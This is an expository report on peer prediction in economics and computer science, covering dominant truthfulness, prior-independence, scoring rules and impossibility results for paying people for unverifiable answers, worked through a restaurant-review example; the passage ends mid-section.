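# Dominant truthfulness and prior-independence in peer prediction

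## Paying for answers that nobody can check

Peer prediction is a branch of economics and computer science that studies how to pay people for honest answers when nobody can check them. A designer puts the same question to several people and pays each person based on how their answer compares with someone else's. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) gave the field its name with a payment method for product reviews and reputation systems. Later researchers have pursued two guarantees that this method lacks. Under dominant truthfulness, honest answers earn a person the highest payment on average, whatever the others do. Under prior-independence, the designer can set the payment rule without knowing how opinions vary across the population.

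A website may ask diners whether they would go back to a restaurant. Only the diner knows the answer, and no later event will confirm it. Peer grades in a large online course also go unchecked, because the instructor is able to judge the essays but has too many to mark. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) adds the case of companies that collect human preferences to train language models. A flat fee pays careless respondents as much as careful ones. Even people with an opinion may withhold it out of kindness to the restaurant's owner or fear of retaliation.

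The payment can be something other than money. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) mentions points that convey status and marks that count towards a student's grade. The theory does require that people value the payment in proportion to its size and have no other stake in what they report, so it does not cover a diner who gives a favourite restaurant a bad review to keep the queue short.

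### Signals, reports and the prior

In the standard model, an agent and a peer answer the same question. Each has a private *signal*, the answer they believe, and gives a *report*, which may differ from the signal. The *alphabet* is the set of possible answers, which here are "yes" and "no" but could be one to five stars in another setting. The *prior* is the joint probability distribution of the two signals, written as a matrix U with the agent's signals as rows and the peer's as columns. A *mechanism* is the set of rules for what people may report and what they earn for it.

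This report uses the following prior as an example throughout. A diner is asked whether they would go back to a restaurant, and most of the restaurants are popular.

| | Peer's signal is "yes" | Peer's signal is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's signal is "yes" | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Agent's signal is "no" | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The first row sums to 0.82, the probability that the agent's signal is "yes". Dividing each entry in a row by the row's sum gives what the agent should believe about the peer. An agent who liked the food should expect the peer to have liked it too with probability 0.70/0.82, or about 0.854. For an agent who disliked it, the probability that the peer liked it falls from 0.82 to 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67, so "yes" is still the peer's more likely answer.

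A reporting strategy turns signals into reports, possibly with some randomness. It can be written as a matrix T, called a *channel*, whose columns sum to one: each column lists the chances of the various reports for one signal. If the agent uses T and the peer uses S, the pair of reports has the joint distribution T U Sᵀ, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, set up the problem in essentially this form. Honesty is the identity matrix, which leaves U alone. Suppose instead that the agent reports every "yes" faithfully but turns half of the "no" signals into "yes":

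T = [[1, 0.5], [0, 0.5]], so that T U = [[0.76, 0.15], [0.06, 0.03]].

If the peer is honest, the designer receives pairs of reports with distribution T U. The agent's expected payment is the sum, over all possible pairs, of the payment for each pair times its probability under T U. The designer sees only the reports, never U or T, and so cannot tell from a single pair whether the population is enthusiastic or dishonest.

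Asking many similar questions helps, because the pattern of reports across them gives some information about U. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, gives the example of asking people whether they like each of several restaurant chains. The usual assumption is that the questions are *a priori similar*, meaning that the pair of signals on each question is drawn independently from the same U. People may disagree about U as long as they agree that the questions are similar in this sense. With k questions, a payment depends on a list of k report pairs, and its expectation is taken over all such lists.

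Most of the theory also assumes a *consistent strategy*, meaning that a person applies the same channel to each question separately. This is restrictive because people may consider several questions together. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, points out that a student who receives a batch of essays may adjust the marks to one another, for instance to avoid failing everybody. The rest of the argument here requires only one question.

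### Why paying for agreement fails

The obvious scheme is *output agreement*, which pays one dollar if the two reports match and nothing otherwise. In the example, if the peer is honest, an agent whose signal is "no" expects 33 cents from an honest report and 67 cents from reporting "yes". Averaged over all signals, an honest agent earns 0.70 + 0.06 = 0.76 dollars, while an agent who always reports "yes" earns 0.82. The half-dishonest channel above earns 0.79, so the expected payment rises with each step away from honesty.

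In *A Geometric Method to Construct Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms*, Frongillo and Witkowski state that the scheme works exactly when each person, whatever their signal, thinks the peer is most likely to have the same one. Diners who agree closely about good and bad restaurants might meet this condition. The diners in the example do not, because those who had a bad meal know they are in a minority, and a review site needs their reports most. Miller and colleagues describe the same problem with an eBay seller who has a spotless record. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to be happy, so if payment depends on agreement, the buyer won't report the bad experience.

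People have nonetheless used output agreement at scale. In the ESP game, two players see the same image and score when they type the same word, and the game has produced labels for over a hundred million images. In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) observe that a player who recognises a woodcock may well type "bird" in case the partner doesn't recognise it. They prove that such games have a stable outcome in which players report what is common knowledge between them, rather than what each privately knows. This may be good enough for labelling images, but two diners who have only the prior in common will both report "yes".

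### Scoring a prediction instead

Miller and colleagues kept the comparison with a peer but changed what the designer compares. Their tool is the *proper scoring rule*, which meteorologists first used to grade weather forecasts. A forecaster states a probability, the event happens or doesn't, and the rule turns the two into a score. Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, define a rule as *strictly proper* if stating the probability they believe gives forecasters a strictly higher expected score than stating any other.

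The quadratic rule is one of these. For a forecast that gives "yes" the probability q, the score is

- 2q − q² − (1 − q)² if the outcome is "yes",
- 2(1 − q) − q² − (1 − q)² if the outcome is "no".

If the forecaster believes that "yes" has probability p, the expected score is p² + (1 − p)² − 2(p − q)². Only the last term depends on the forecast q, and it is zero exactly when q = p. The expected score falls as q moves away from p, so a forecaster who has to choose from a short list of forecasts does best with the one nearest to p.

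Asking diners for probabilities would be tedious, and the mechanism avoids it. The agent reports only "yes" or "no". The designer looks up what someone with that signal ought to believe about the peer, treats that belief as the agent's forecast, and scores it against what the peer reported. In the example a report of "yes" stands for the forecast 0.854 and a report of "no" for the forecast 0.667. Under the quadratic rule the payments are:

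| | Peer reports "yes" | Peer reports "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports "yes" | 0.957 | −0.457 |
| Agent reports "no" | 0.778 | 0.111 |

Suppose the peer is honest. If the agent's signal is "no", an honest report earns 2/3 × 0.778 + 1/3 × 0.111 = 0.556 on average, and reporting "yes" earns 2/3 × 0.957 − 1/3 × 0.457 = 0.486. If the signal is "yes", an honest report earns 0.750 on average and reporting "no" earns 0.680. An honest report therefore earns 0.070 more with either signal.

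Oddly, an agent who reports "no" earns more when the peer disagrees. But the agent's incentive depends on the comparison within each column. If the peer says "yes", the agent earns 0.179 less by reporting "no" than by reporting "yes". If the peer says "no", the agent earns 0.569 more. For someone who had a bad meal, the second case is only half as likely, but the gain is more than three times the loss, so reporting "no" earns more on average.

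In the general proof, if the peer is honest, the agent's belief about the peer's report is the row of U for the agent's signal, divided by its sum. An honest report makes the designer score that belief, and a strictly proper rule gives any other belief a lower expected score. The only condition is *stochastic relevance*, which means that different signals must lead to different beliefs about the peer's report. If two signals lead to the same belief, no payment based on the peer's report can distinguish them.

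Multiplying all the payments by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change which strategy earns more. Adding 0.5 here removes the negative entry. Multiplication matters when forming an opinion takes effort. A diner who reports "yes" without tasting earns 0.703 on average, against 0.715 for tasting and reporting honestly, so the reward for trying is only about 0.013. If the diner needs ten cents to make the effort worthwhile, the designer must pay roughly eight dollars per point.

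All of this assumes that the peer is honest. If the peer always reports "yes", the agent's best reply is also "yes", and both earn 0.957, compared with an average of 0.715 when both are honest. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) lists equilibria like this one as one of the two main obstacles to using peer prediction in practice, along with the designer's need to know the prior.

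### When the designer has the wrong prior

Keep the diners as they are, and suppose the designer is mistaken about them. Perhaps the estimates come from a city with worse restaurants. The designer thinks a peer will say "yes" with probability 0.6 if the agent's signal is "yes" and 0.3 if it is "no". The same quadratic rule now produces this table:

| | Peer reports "yes" | Peer reports "no" |
|---|---|---|
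| Agent reports "yes" | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Agent reports "no" | 0.02 | 0.82 |

An agent who had a bad meal still believes that an honest peer will say "yes" with probability 2/3, so the agent earns 0.547 on average by reporting "yes" and 0.287 by reporting "no". An agent who had a good meal also prefers "yes", which earns 0.621 on average, compared with 0.137 for "no". So everyone reports "yes" and the designer learns nothing about any restaurant.

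The reason is the nearest-forecast property. The agent can choose between the forecasts 0.6 and 0.3, and anyone whose true belief is above the halfway point, 0.45, does better with 0.6. That includes both kinds of diner, whose beliefs are 0.667 and 0.854. With the correct prior, the halfway point was 0.76, which lies between those two beliefs. Changing the scoring rule would not help the designer. Under the logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the dividing line is about 0.447, still below both beliefs.

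A designer can guess wrong and still get honest answers. Guesses of 0.9 and 0.6, for example, would put the dividing line at 0.75, which still works. Output agreement also has a dividing line, fixed at 0.5. Frongillo and Witkowski proved a general version of this result for any number of answers. A payment table that depends only on the two reports divides the possible beliefs into regions, one for each report. People are honest only if their beliefs fall in the right regions, and no division achieves this for every prior.

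The less slack the payments have, the smaller the error that can do damage. Jurca and Faltings, in *Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments*, computed the lowest payments that would keep buyers honest when each could gain 0.05 from a lie, with the price of the product set to 1. The designer in their example thinks a product is good with probability 0.80. A buyer who thinks the probability is 0.82, and then has a bad experience, expects 0.082 from reporting it and 0.087 from claiming a good one. A difference of two percentage points is enough to make lying more profitable, because the minimum payments leave honesty almost no margin. A designer could widen that margin by paying more.

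Miller and colleagues recognised this difficulty and suggested that where a site has a long record of ratings, the designer can estimate the prior from it, and most raters will trust the estimate. This does not help with a new subject. In their example, a research funder opens a programme in a field with few earlier proposals, and the programme officer and reviewers may all start from different expectations. For such cases, Miller and colleagues suggested letting raters state their prior beliefs along with their signals.

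Jurca and Faltings showed how a buyer can exploit that offer when lying also brings an outside gain. After the bad experience, the buyer in their example declares a prior belief of only 0.11 that the product is good, then reports high quality. From these two lies the designer arrives at the buyer's true belief about the product, so the forecast scores well and the buyer also keeps the outside gain. The buyer receives 0.176 in total, compared with 0.088 for being honest about both the prior and the experience. Collecting the prior before the buyer tries the product, as Miller and colleagues had also proposed, closes this loophole. But an intermediary then has to enforce this order, and every buyer has to fill in a probability distribution before receiving the product.

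## What the two guarantees say and how they are related

The payments that Miller and colleagues proposed make honesty the best choice if the peer is honest and the designer has the right prior. Dominant truthfulness removes the first condition, and prior-independence removes the second. Researchers use both terms in several senses, some so weak that a flat fee satisfies them. The two guarantees are closely linked. If a single payment rule makes honesty the best reply to an honest peer under every possible prior, it also makes honesty the best reply to a dishonest peer who treats each question separately.

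### Dominance and strictness

Kong defines dominant truthfulness by two clauses:

- *Dominance.* Honest reporting maximises an agent's expected payment whatever strategies the others use.
- *Strictness.* If the agent believes that at least one informative peer will be honest, honest reporting earns strictly more than any other strategy except a relabelling.

Let E(T, S) be the agent's expected payment when it uses channel T and the peer uses S, and let I be the honest strategy. The dominance clause is that E(I, S) ≥ E(T, S) for every T and S. The peer's strategy is the same on both sides, so the inequality compares only the agent's own strategies. As Frongillo notes, "whatever strategies" covers only consistent strategies.

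A *relabelling* swaps the names of the answers one for one, such as reporting "no" for every "yes" and "yes" for every "no". It loses no information, and a designer who doesn't know the prior cannot always pay less for it than for honesty. A peer is *informative* if the matrix U for that peer has a non-zero determinant. For the diners the determinant is 0.70 × 0.06 − 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.0276. With two possible answers, the determinant is zero only if the signals are independent. With three or more, it can be zero even when the signals are related, and the strictness clause then doesn't apply.

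Strictness has to depend on what the peer does. Suppose the peer always reports "yes" and an honest agent reports "yes" on 82% of questions on average. An agent who never tastes the food could report "yes" at random with probability 0.82. Either agent's reports, paired with the peer's, have the same distribution, so no payment based on the reports can favour the honest agent.

Without the strictness clause, the definition would be easy to meet. A designer who pays one dollar for every answer has E(T, S) = 1 for all strategies and all priors. Honesty maximises the payment because every strategy earns the same amount, and the designer needs no knowledge of the population. Any payment that depends only on the peer's report would also meet the definition. But none of these payments gives anyone a reason to be careful or honest, so the hard part of the design is making honesty strictly better.

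Definitions differ in how much strictness they require. Kong (2021), in *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks*, requires honesty to earn strictly more only than *uninformative* strategies, whose reports do not depend on the signal, and only when the others are honest. This excludes the flat fee but would still allow a diner who reports "yes" for half of the bad meals to earn as much as an honest one. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, require only the dominance clause for a mechanism to be dominantly truthful, so the flat fee qualifies. They call a mechanism strictly dominantly truthful if, when the peer is honest, honesty also earns strictly more than every strategy except relabellings. *Weak dominance* is a clearer name for the dominance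 clause on its own.

### The difference from an auction

The best-known example of a dominant strategy is honest bidding in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth 100 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is 80, an honest bid of 100 wins and gains 20. Bidding higher changes nothing, and bidding below 80 forfeits the gain. If the highest rival bid is 120, the honest bidder loses the auction, but winning would mean paying 120 for a painting worth 100. No other bid does better than the honest one, whatever the rivals bid, so the bidder doesn't need to know how likely their bids are.

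Dominance in peer prediction applies to payments averaged over random signals, so an honest person can learn what the peer reported and see that a lie would have paid more. Under the quadratic rule, for example, a diner who honestly reports "no" when the peer reports "yes" earns 0.179 less than they would have by lying.

A payment rule can remove this kind of regret only by ignoring what the agent reports. Hold the peer's list of reports fixed, so that the agent's payment depends only on the agent's own list. Let A and B be any two lists of signals. If honesty is always best, reporting A must pay at least as much as reporting B, because the agent's signals could be A, and reporting B must pay at least as much as reporting A, because they could be B. The two reports therefore pay the same, and since A and B can be any lists, every report pays the same.

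An auction avoids this because a bidder's gain includes the painting's value to them, so two bidders who face the same rivals can prefer different bids. A diner's opinion doesn't directly affect the payment. It matters only as evidence about what the peer will report, and that evidence is useless to someone who already has the peer's reports.

A guarantee about averages may not be enough for a student who cares only about reaching a grade boundary. For such cases Zhang and colleagues define *stochastically dominant truthfulness*, which means that when the peer is honest, honesty is at least as likely as any other strategy to earn t or more, for every amount t. Anyone who prefers more to less then does best by being honest. This property assumes an honest peer, so it is not a form of dominant truthfulness despite the similar name. Zhang and colleagues found no existing mechanism that has it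 under all priors without modification.

### Other truthfulness guarantees

Three other guarantees are common in the literature. The weakest is a *truthful equilibrium*, in which honesty is a best reply when everyone else is honest. Shnayder and colleagues define two stronger ones, *informed truthfulness* and *strong truthfulness*, which also compare the case where everyone is honest with every other combination of strategies.

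| Guarantee | Condition, for every T and S | When a tie is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful equilibrium | E(I, I) ≥ E(T, I) | Always |
| Informed truthfulness | E(I, I) ≥ E(T, S) | Only if both people's reports depend on their signals |
| Strong truthfulness | E(I, I) ≥ E(T, S) | Only if both people use the same relabelling |
| Dominant truthfulness | E(I, S) ≥ E(T, S) | Against an honest, informative peer, only for a relabelling |

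A grid can show how the guarantees differ. It has a row for each strategy of the agent, a column for each strategy of the peer, and the agent's expected payment in each cell. In a truthful equilibrium, the honest row has the highest payment in the honest column. Under dominance, the honest row has the highest payment in every column. Under informed or strong truthfulness, the cell where both are honest has the highest payment in the grid. Each of these stronger guarantees therefore implies a truthful equilibrium, and strong truthfulness implies informed truthfulness.

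Dominance does not imply informed truthfulness, because it compares an agent's strategies only while the peer's strategy is held fixed. Suppose the designer of a dominantly truthful mechanism pays each agent an extra ten dollars for every question on which their peer reports "yes". An agent's own reports don't affect this bonus, so both of Kong's clauses still hold. But two diners who always report "yes" each collect ten dollars per question in bonuses, while two honest diners each collect 8.20 on average. If the original payments favour honesty by less than 1.80 per question, both diners are better off when both always report "yes" than when both are honest.

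Kong and Schoenebeck give a less contrived example. They pay the agent for how much their report improves a forecast of the peer's report, as measured by a proper scoring rule. The agent cannot raise this payment by distorting reports, but the peer sometimes can. Under the quadratic rule, the improvement is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities of the peer's reports. Suppose the agent's signal raises the probabilities that the peer reports "excellent" and "good" by 0.1 each and lowers the probability of "poor" by 0.2. The improvement is then 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06. If the peer starts reporting "good" for excellent meals as well, the peer's reports become less informative, but the changes become 0.2 and −0.2, and the agent's payment rises by a third to 0.08.

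To rule this out, Kong and Schoenebeck define a stronger property, *truth-monotonicity*: when an honest person turns dishonest, nobody's expected payment rises, whatever the others are doing. For two people this gives

E(T, S) ≤ E(I, S) ≤ E(I, I).

The first inequality is dominance. Under the second, an honest agent never profits from a peer's dishonesty. Together they make the payment highest when both are honest. Aznag and colleagues make the same distinction. A payment is dominantly truthful for an agent if that agent cannot raise it by distorting reports. Ensuring that the peer cannot raise it either is a further requirement. A designer who meets both requirements can pay the two agents the same amount.

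### What prior-independence can mean

Many papers call prior-independent mechanisms *detail-free*. Either term can refer to what the designer knows, what the participants believe, or the range of populations for which the mechanism rewards honesty.

Prior-independence usually means that the designer can use one payment rule that works for every prior. Miller and colleagues showed something weaker, that for each prior with stochastic relevance there is a payment rule that works, but the rule may depend on the prior. Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, requires the designer to fix the rule in advance and the incentives to hold under every prior. Shnayder and colleagues' main mechanism falls in between, because the designer needs to know which pairs of signals are positively correlated, but not how strongly.

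A mechanism whose designer does not need to know the participants' prior may still require them to share one. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks people to give their own answers and to forecast others'. Its designer needs no prior, but the proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that all participants have the same one. In the model with many questions, people may disagree about U. Kong also does not require U to be symmetric, so a diner may think the peer is easier to please.

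This freedom exists because the rule works under every prior. A diner who is wrong about the population still expects honesty to do best. So does a diner who is unsure which of several priors is right, because honesty does at least as well as any given channel under each of them and therefore also on average.

The range of priors a mechanism works for matters as much as whether its designer needs to know the prior. Output agreement requires no knowledge of the prior, but it fails for populations like the diners. In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a mechanism for yes-or-no questions that pays for agreement beyond what chance would produce. It also needs no estimate of the prior, but it requires the two people's signals to be positively correlated.

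Shnayder and colleagues studied how this mechanism extends to more than two answers. They proved it strongly truthful when the prior is *categorical*, meaning that receiving one signal lowers the probability that the peer received any other. They also examined 325,523 peer assessments of 104 questions in online courses. Most questions with three or more possible marks failed the condition because neighbouring marks are positively correlated. A student who gives an essay two out of five has reason to think that a three from someone else is more likely too. A designer who uses a mechanism that works only for some priors still has to know that the population's prior is one of them.

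### Reasons for wanting both

The economist Robert Wilson made the general case for rules of this kind in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of Trading Processes* (1987). Wilson thought game theory was well suited to analysing the rules of a market, which everybody can know, but less so when it also assumes that everybody knows what probabilities the others have in mind. He wanted theorists to rely on such assumptions less and less. The point applies strongly to peer prediction, because a website can publish its payment rule but nobody can look up the prior. If the designer has the wrong prior, the reports may not reveal the mistake. For example, if all diners report "yes", the designer may conclude that the restaurants are good.

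Dominance removes a different piece of guesswork, because the diner doesn't have to predict whether the peer will be honest. In a truthful equilibrium, a diner has a reason to be honest only if the peer is honest, and the peer is usually a stranger who may be careless, biased or trying to game the system. With dominance, the designer can also tell participants, simply and truthfully, that no other way of answering pays more on average than honesty.

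The advice is more about what to report than whether to make an effort. If everyone else guesses, a diner gains nothing by tasting the food, and Kong and Schoenebeck accept that no mechanism of this type can motivate effort in that situation. For a class of mechanisms with suitable payments, they show that each person will work and report honestly if they expect more than a certain number of others to do so. This threshold is higher for people who find the work harder. Participants may therefore still have to predict what others will do before deciding whether to taste the food.

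### Honesty under every prior implies dominance

Suppose a fixed payment rule has a truthful equilibrium under every prior. Let f(W) be the agent's expected payment when the pairs of reports have joint distribution W. Because the rule is fixed, f is the same function under every prior, and the prior and the strategies affect the expected payment only through W. Weak dominance follows in four steps.

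1. If the agent uses T and the peer uses S, the reports have distribution T U Sᵀ.
2. Let V = U Sᵀ, which is the joint distribution of the agent's signal and the peer's report. Its entries are non-negative and sum to one, so V could itself be the prior of some other population.
3. In that population, honesty is a best reply to an honest peer, so f(T V) ≤ f(V) for every T.
4. Putting U Sᵀ back in place of V gives f(T U Sᵀ) ≤ f(U Sᵀ), which is the dominance clause for a peer who uses S.

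Suppose the diner's peer turns half of the "no" signals into "yes". Then

V = U Sᵀ = [[0.76, 0.06], [0.15, 0.03]].

The same matrix describes an honest peer who likes 91% of restaurants and an agent who likes 82%. In both cases, an agent who had a bad meal expects the peer to report "yes" with probability 0.15/0.18, or about 0.83. The agent faces the same payments with the same probabilities, so the same strategy is best. Kong uses this substitution to prove that determinant-based payments are dominantly truthful, but the steps above do not depend on any particular payment.

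They do depend on using the same rule for both U and V. The quadratic payments of Miller and colleagues don't meet this condition, because the designer computes a different payment table for each prior. Under the table for the original diners, a diner expects to earn more by reporting "yes" when the probability that the peer reports "yes" is above 0.76. With the half-dishonest peer, diners who had a good meal put that probability at 0.93 and diners who had a bad one put it at 0.83, so both report "yes".

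The determinant of V is the determinant of U times that of S, here 0.0276 × 0.5 = 0.0138. Because this is not zero, a rule that makes honesty strictly better than every strategy except relabellings whenever the determinant is nonzero also does so against this half-dishonest peer. Kong's strictness clause requires this only against an honest peer.

In the other direction, dominant truthfulness implies a truthful equilibrium, since the peer might be honest. Aznag and colleagues show that any joint distribution can arise from two people who always have the same signal, one of whom distorts it. For example, the original diners are indistinguishable from a pair who always agree, with 82% good meals, where the peer reports "yes" after 85.4% of the good meals and 66.7% of the bad ones. The designer therefore cannot tell honest people who disagree from people who agree but misreport. So if a fixed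 rule is weakly dominantly truthful for all populations in which people always agree, it has a truthful equilibrium under every prior.

By the same reasoning, dominance guarantees little when the peer's reports carry no information. The agent's expected payment can then depend only on the frequencies of its own reports, and it can produce any frequencies without looking at its signals. If honesty is best for two agents whose signals have different frequencies, both sets of frequencies must earn the same expected payment. Every strategy therefore earns the same. "Everyone always reports yes" remains an equilibrium, as it was under the quadratic payments, but a diner who reports honestly anyway no longer loses by doing so.

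Truthful equilibrium and dominance come apart when the guarantee covers only some priors, because V may fall outside the class even though U is inside it. Suppose a rule works for all positively correlated priors on yes-or-no questions, which are the ones with a positive determinant. If the peer swaps the two answers, the diners' prior becomes

V = [[0.12, 0.70], [0.06, 0.12]],

with determinant −0.0276. The guarantee says nothing about this case. Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism is an instance: it has a truthful equilibrium for every positively correlated prior, but, as Kong and Schoenebeck point out, honesty is not a dominant strategy in it. The damage is limited, though. As long as the peer is more likely to report "yes" after a good meal than after a bad one, S has a positive determinant and V stays in the class. Honesty is then still the best reply, however biased the peer may be.

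Other classes of priors are less robust to misreporting by the peer. Output agreement works if a diner who had a bad meal believes with probability 0.6 that the peer had one too. If the peer hides half of the bad meals, the probability that the peer reports "no" drops to 0.3, and the diner should switch to "yes". A categorical prior with three or more answers stops being categorical if the peer merges two of them, for example by giving four stars to every restaurant that deserves four or five.

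A class of priors that is closed under every distortion by the peer must be large. If it contains a prior in which the two people's signals always agree, Aznag and colleagues' result implies that it also contains every other prior in which the agent's signals have the same frequencies, including priors in which the two people's signals are unrelated or opposed.

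## What a single question can and cannot achieve

A *minimal* mechanism asks people only for their signals, not for forecasts of what others will say. For one yes-or-no question and one peer, it is a table of four payments M(x, y), where x is the agent's report and y is the peer's. No such table makes honesty a dominant strategy in Kong's strict sense, even if the designer knows the prior. If the designer doesn't know the prior, no table gives even a strict truthful equilibrium for every population. Also asking for forecasts can restore that equilibrium, but it can't make honesty dominant.

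### A peer who always says "yes"

If the peer reports "yes" whatever the food was like, the agent earns M(yes, yes) for reporting "yes" and M(no, yes) for reporting "no", regardless of its own signal. Honesty can be optimal after both signals only if these two payments are equal, by the same reasoning as for payments that leave no regret. Likewise, if the peer always reports "no", M(yes, no) must equal M(no, no). The two entries in each column of the table are therefore equal, so the payment does not depend on the agent's report.

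The proof's only assumption about the prior is that both signals can occur, so knowing the exact prior does not help the designer. With more answers or more peers, the same comparison applies to every combination of fixed reports.

Forecasts don't help either. Suppose people send longer messages, each with a signal and a forecast, and fix the messages that everyone else sends. The agent's payment now depends only on the agent's own message. Under dominance, the honest message after a good meal and the honest message after a bad meal must both be optimal, so they earn the same. This is true for every combination of other people's messages, and therefore also on average when the others are honest. A diner could send the bad-meal message after a good meal and lose nothing, which violates strictness. (If some people answer after seeing the agent's report, the argument fixes their plans for responding.)

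With several questions, a peer who uses a consistent strategy can guarantee only lists that repeat one answer, not lists such as "yes, no, no". This proof therefore no longer rules out every useful payment.

### Equal beliefs after different signals

Now drop dominance and assume that the peer is honest. Compare the diners with people in a second city, where only half of the meals are good and the prior is

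[[1/3, 1/6], [1/6, 1/3]].

A person there who had a good meal believes that the peer had one too with probability (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. In the first city, a diner who had a *bad* meal believes the same thing. Under any fixed table, both of them expect

- 2/3 × M(yes, yes) + 1/3 × M(yes, no) from reporting "yes",
- 2/3 × M(no, yes) + 1/3 × M(no, no) from reporting "no".

No table can make honesty strictly better for both diners, because the second amount would have to be larger than the first for the diner in the first city and smaller than the first for the diner in the second city.

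Excluding unusual populations wouldn't solve the problem, because both cities have symmetric priors and positively correlated signals. Allowing ties doesn't help much either. Any belief strictly between 0 and 1 can follow a good meal in one population and a bad meal in another. For honesty to be at least weakly optimal in every population, the two reports must therefore earn the same expected payment at every such belief, which again means that the payment can't depend on the report.

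Frongillo and Witkowski (2017), in *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction*, credit Jurca and Faltings with first stating, in 2011, that no minimal mechanism is truthful for all priors with stochastic relevance. Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, prove a more general version for a designer who knows only that the prior belongs to some set. A strictly truthful mechanism for one question can exist only if no belief about other people's reports can accompany two different honest reports, even under different priors in the set. They call this condition *robust stochastic relevance*. Even a set containing only the priors of the two cities violates it.

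Other impossibility results rest on different assumptions. Radanovic and Faltings (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, studied what restrictions a mechanism needs when the participants share a prior that the designer doesn't know. Their results assume that people's signals are independent draws from the same distribution, given a hidden state such as the restaurant's quality.

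Zhang and Chen dropped that restriction on the signals but kept the common prior. They proved that if two of a person's possible signals lead to the same belief about everyone else's signals, no mechanism has a strict truthful equilibrium, even if the designer knows the prior or the mechanism asks for more than the signal. If the beliefs differ, a designer who knows the prior can always create a strict truthful equilibrium by scoring the joint forecast of everyone else's reports that each signal implies.

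Suppose Bob and Chloe each toss a fair coin and Alice sees only whether the two coins match. Her signal gives her no information about either coin alone, but it rules out half of the possible pairs. Miller and colleagues' condition would exclude this case because it compares beliefs about a single peer, whereas Zhang and Chen's condition includes it because it considers both peers together.

### Payment tables as dividing lines

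The equal-beliefs proof shows that a minimal rule cannot work everywhere. Frongillo and Witkowski's geometric result describes exactly where each rule does work.

If there are two possible answers, the agent's expected payment for each report is a straight-line function of the agent's belief that the peer will report "yes", because an expected payment is an average weighted by that belief. With this belief on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, the two lines for a useful rule cross at one point c. "No" earns more to the left of c and "yes" earns more to the right. People are honest if every belief that follows a bad meal lies to the left of c and every belief that follows a good meal lies to the right.

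Output agreement's dividing line of 0.5 works only for the second city, where the beliefs are 0.333 and 0.667, and the quadratic table's line of 0.76 works only for the first. No single line works for both cities, because 0.667 has to fall below the line in the first city and above it in the second.

Once c is fixed, reporting "yes" must earn α(1 − c) more than reporting "no" when the peer says "yes", and αc less when the peer says "no", for some positive α. In the quadratic table these amounts are 0.179 and 0.569, which gives c = 0.76 and α = 0.75. The designer can still change the stakes through α or add a bonus that depends only on the peer's report, but any other change moves the dividing line.

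With more answers, the picture becomes a *power diagram*. The designer gives each report x a point v, called a site, and a number w, called a weight. Each belief p then belongs to the report with the smallest value of

‖p − v‖² − w.

If all the weights are equal, each belief belongs to the nearest site. A larger weight gives a report a larger region. To turn a payment table into such a diagram, Frongillo and Witkowski take the row of payments for report x as the site v and its squared length ‖v‖² as the weight. The expression above becomes ‖p‖² − 2p·v, where p·v is the expected payment for reporting x, so the report with the smallest value has the highest expected payment. A reverse calculation turns any power diagram into a payment table.

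For three answers, the possible beliefs form a triangle, and the rule divides it into three regions with straight boundaries. Each boundary must also be perpendicular to the line through the sites of the two regions it separates, so not every division with straight boundaries works. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) contains the underlying theorem about forecasts and mentions Borgwardt and Frongillo's linear program for testing whether a proposed division is a power diagram.

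The equivalence applies when there is one question, the peer is honest, and the payment depends only on the agent's and the peer's reports. Honesty must be strictly best, so beliefs can't lie on a boundary between regions. The result does not require a common prior, so diners may disagree about the population as long as each person's beliefs fall in the right regions. Zheng and colleagues restate the result for a designer with a set of possible priors. In their version, a strictly truthful rule exists exactly when some power diagram gives each report its own region, with all the beliefs that could accompany that report inside it.

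A designer may therefore need much less than the full prior. Jurca and Faltings's *1/p mechanism* pays for a match, but divides the payment by a number y(x) the designer chooses for the matching answer x. Suppose the designer knows that 82% of meals are good. A match on "yes" pays 1/0.82 = 1.22 and a match on "no" pays 1/0.18 = 5.56, so a diner should answer "yes" only if they believe the chance that the other diner says "yes" is above 0.82. After a bad meal, a diner expects 1.85 from honesty and 0.81 from lying. After a good meal, the figures are 1.04 and 0.81. The designer doesn't need to know how strongly the signals are correlated, because any positive correlation puts a diner's belief above 0.82 after a good meal and below it after a bad one.

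The *shadowing method* also starts from a distribution y. It moves y slightly towards the answer that the agent reports and gives the agent the quadratic score of the result. With two possible answers, it has the same boundary as the 1/p mechanism. With three or more, the boundaries generally differ, and each method is truthful for some beliefs where the other is not.

### Letting participants supply the prior

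The designer still needs a source for y. Miller and colleagues suggested using past ratings, but Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, point out that this is circular. If people gave those ratings honestly without a suitable payment, the site didn't need one, and if they weren't honest, the ratings are a poor guide to the prior.

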